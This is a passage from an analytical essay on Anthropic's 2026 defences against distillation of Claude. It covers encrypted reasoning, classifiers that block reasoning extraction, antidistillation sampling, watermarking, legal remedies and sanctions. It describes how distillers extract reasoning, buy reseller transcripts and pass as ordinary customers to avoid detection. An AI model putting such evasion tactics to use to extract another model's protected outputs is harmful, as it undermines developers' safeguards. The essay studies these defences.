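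Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and the API returns the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer sends the encrypted reasoning back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes new restrictions on reusing this reasoning. On the newest models, a customer must return it with the preceding conversation unchanged. On some of these models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that produced the reasoning or a linked account can reuse it.

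Classifiers also look for and block attempts to extract the reasoning, with a reported false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard whose false-positive rate is below 0.1%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

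Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that the new methods have cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. The figure refers to reasoning, since Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The range is wide, because a 90% cut leaves ten times as much as a 99% cut. Anthropic also can't count extraction it doesn't detect, so the real fall is smaller if some distillers now pass as ordinary customers.

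Even a 99% cut could leave a distiller with plenty of data. The same cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. A 90% cut would leave 15 million. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's percentage is for reasoning tokens rather than exchanges, and the remaining exchanges might be less useful.

Researchers have also tried to make the text itself bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the probabilities from which the teacher picks each token. In simplified form, the new probability is

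$$\tilde p(y_t) \propto p(y_t)\,e^{\lambda d(y_t)}$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's usual probability for a token, $d$ estimates how much learning from that token would harm a student, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $d$ gets. Suppose the teacher would normally choose between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $d$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With $\lambda = 1$, the second word's probability rises to about 0.64. The teacher still writes plausible text, but it uses words that would harm a student more often. If a developer sets $\lambda$ too high, the text also gets worse for paying customers.

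Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, instead alter the reasoning after the teacher model has generated it, either to make it less useful for training or to plant a watermark that the owner can later detect in a student model. The watermark wouldn't prevent copying, but it could provide the public evidence that Anthropic's accusations lack.

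### The cost to customers and to Anthropic

Nearly all requests to Claude are legitimate, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% matters. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifiers catch 90% of these. Out of a million requests, they would correctly block 900 and could wrongly block up to 999. If they wrongly blocked that many, about half of the blocked requests would come from honest customers, and Anthropic would charge them for each one. Most would lose very little money. A suspended account costs a business much more, and the anonymous customer who blamed regression tests for an accusation seems to have feared a suspension.

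The new rules for encrypted reasoning also create work for developers. Many programs replace old messages with a summary to shorten a long conversation, or change which tools Claude can use partway through. Anthropic acknowledges that such changes have legitimate uses and offers other ways to make them. A developer who hasn't updated a program can have the API discard the affected reasoning, but without it Claude may produce many more tokens, which the developer pays for. The rule about unchanged conversations at first covered only API accounts created since August 31, but it covers everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

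In return, outsiders can't use the encrypted reasoning to recover customers' private information if a transcript leaks, and conversations that stay the same are cheaper to process. But people studying how Claude reaches its answers have less evidence. Hidden reasoning can also make distillation harder to detect from outside, as Rawat and colleagues found with models distilled from R1.

许 reports that Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing to sell trillions of tokens to distillers. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $10 million. Anthropic couldn't have kept all of that money, because some of the payments were fraudulent. Still, a developer that does nothing earns revenue from the distillers who do pay, and also saves the cost of the defences.

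A lab with weaker defences may gain business from distillers that other labs turn away. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to collect hacking solutions from Claude Fable but gave up because of that model's safeguards. Zhipu then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, which its staff thought were less well protected. Anthropic's defences therefore work best if its competitors adopt similar ones, and it published them partly to encourage this.

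Blocking requests on dangerous subjects may not be enough either. Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. This claim is more specific than the company's February prediction about missing safeguards, and other researchers could test it on open models.

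### What a court could do

Copyright probably gives a developer little help, because American law protects only works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its sole author. A person who edits Claude's answer may have rights in the changes, but the raw text of most answers probably has no copyright. Any right that does exist may belong to the customer. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture and gave it to the user, because he had made creative choices in his prompts and settings.

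Copyright also covers wording, not skills or methods. A student model that has learned to fix bugs as Claude does needn't reproduce any of Claude's sentences. Its developer did copy those sentences to train it, but could argue that this was fair use. In June 2025, Anthropic won a ruling that training on books it had bought was fair use, although the judge didn't excuse its collection of pirated ones. That February, a judge in Delaware had rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a rival research tool. The Ross case is closer to distillation in that the copied material was used to train a competing product, but human editors had written the summaries, whereas distillation uses text written by a model.

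Contract law is more promising, since a lab that opens an account accepts terms that forbid training a competing model. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. If so, SenseTime may have had no contract with Anthropic covering those transcripts. Even if a lab did agree to the terms, the developer would have to prove its losses and then perhaps collect the money in China.

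A court might also refuse to enforce the ban. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data. He reasoned partly that X couldn't use state law, including its terms of service, to control the copying of posts in which it had no copyright. A distiller could argue the same about Claude's answers, though the posts in X's case were public and Anthropic sells access to its service.

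Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Buying a product and studying how it works is legal, but obtaining a secret by misrepresentation can break the law. An answer that any customer can buy is hardly secret, but Claude's encrypted reasoning is a better candidate for protection, and the October restrictions would help Anthropic show that it had tried to keep that reasoning secret. A developer might also argue that millions of answers together reveal something that one answer doesn't. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote, but using a program to collect a large part of the database could still be misappropriation.

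No court seems to have decided whether a company may train a model on a rival's outputs against the rival's wishes. Alibaba might be the easiest of the accused companies to sue, since its shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States. In its June letter, however, Anthropic mentioned both facts to persuade lawmakers to impose penalties.

### Sanctions and other government action

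In April 2026 the White House promised to share information with the labs, help them develop good defences and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Uren criticised the last as only a promise to consider acting. He writes that in mid-June the government was due to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The government held back to avoid a worse quarrel with Beijing.

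The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could help. It would restrict foreign access to American technology through cloud services where that access posed a serious national security risk. The bill was still in committee in late June, according to Fortune (2026).

After Kimi K3 came out in July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build it (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The security agencies issued their advisory in September, and China promised countermeasures if the United States acted against its companies. By then the United States had still mostly issued warnings and threats.

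Uren doubts that penalties would have much effect, because the labs aren't the only customers of resellers. Students, professors and programmers in China also pay them for access to American models, often 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers can charge so little partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers. Closing one lab's accounts doesn't stop this trade. Export controls briefly made Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models unavailable in June. Uren thinks this probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of them, but it also cut off nearly everyone else.

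Uren wrote in July, before the new defences. These don't shut down the resellers, but they make the records less valuable, because a record now contains a summary of Claude's reasoning and an encrypted version that other accounts often can't use. So the trade could survive, as Uren predicts, with distillers getting much less from it, as Anthropic claims.

### ByteDance's own ban

By contrast, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, imposed on itself the 2023 ban that Stan reported. It had reason to be careful. The Verge reported that December that ByteDance had used OpenAI's technology while developing its own model, and OpenAI suspended its account. ByteDance said it had removed GPT-generated data from its training set around the middle of 2023.

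The ban may have held, since ByteDance isn't among the seven labs in Anthropic's September report or the six in the American agencies' advisory. The evidence is weak, because both lists include only companies that were caught, and ByteDance could have bought text from vendors without knowing which model wrote it.

A company's own ban can also cover practices that a rival would never see, such as training on saved grades or choosing a checkpoint by comparing it with a competitor's model. Managers can check the training data themselves. But ByteDance's restraint slowed its progress, if Stan is right, while competitors who ignored the same rules faced few consequences for years. Few companies are likely to follow its example unless they see some benefit, such as knowing where their models' habits come from.

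### Skill is easier to protect than traits

Anthropic designed its defences to protect Claude's skills. They probably do much less to stop Claude's traits from spreading, because a student model can pick up traits from far less text than it needs to learn skills. Answers to 1,000 everyday questions were enough to make OLMo-3 call itself Claude, and 6,943 worked answers were enough to change how careful Tang and Yen's students were. A customer could collect that many ordinary answers without trying to extract hidden reasoning, so a classifier that looks for such attempts would have nothing to detect.

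Tang and Yen's answers included the teacher's reasoning, so hiding it might weaken the effect. Anthropic could test this by repeating its comparison of full traces and summaries, this time measuring the students' harm avoidance as well as their programming. Summaries might pass on traits better than skill. A summary of how Claude fixed a bug leaves out many steps, but it may keep the considerations Claude treated as important, such as whether a change was risky. The difference between Tang and Yen's students also remained after paraphrasing, which resembles summarising in some ways.

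Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't keep its preferences out of the grades it gives. If Zhipu asks Claude which of two solutions is better, the answer reflects Claude's preferences even if Zhipu can't see the reasoning.

Savani and colleagues' method makes text worse for training by choosing words that reduce what a student model learns about a task, but those words might also change how cautious or honest the student is. A developer could test for this before using the method, which might otherwise make a rival's model less safe as well as less capable.

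The defences may also make it harder to know which model a student learned from. A lab that can't get enough outputs from Claude may turn to another company's model, as Zhipu did, or buy transcripts from resellers. Uren notes that some resellers charge for a leading model and secretly use a cheaper one. A lab that bought from them couldn't identify the teacher model, so it couldn't look up that model's known faults.

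A lab that does know its teacher has a reason to keep quiet if the teacher's owner forbids distillation. DeepSeek could name R1 as the teacher of its small Qwen and Llama models because it owned R1. If it had used Claude, saying so would have meant admitting that it broke Anthropic's terms. Some safety researchers want companies to disclose where their training data came from, but the bans give distillers a reason to hide it.
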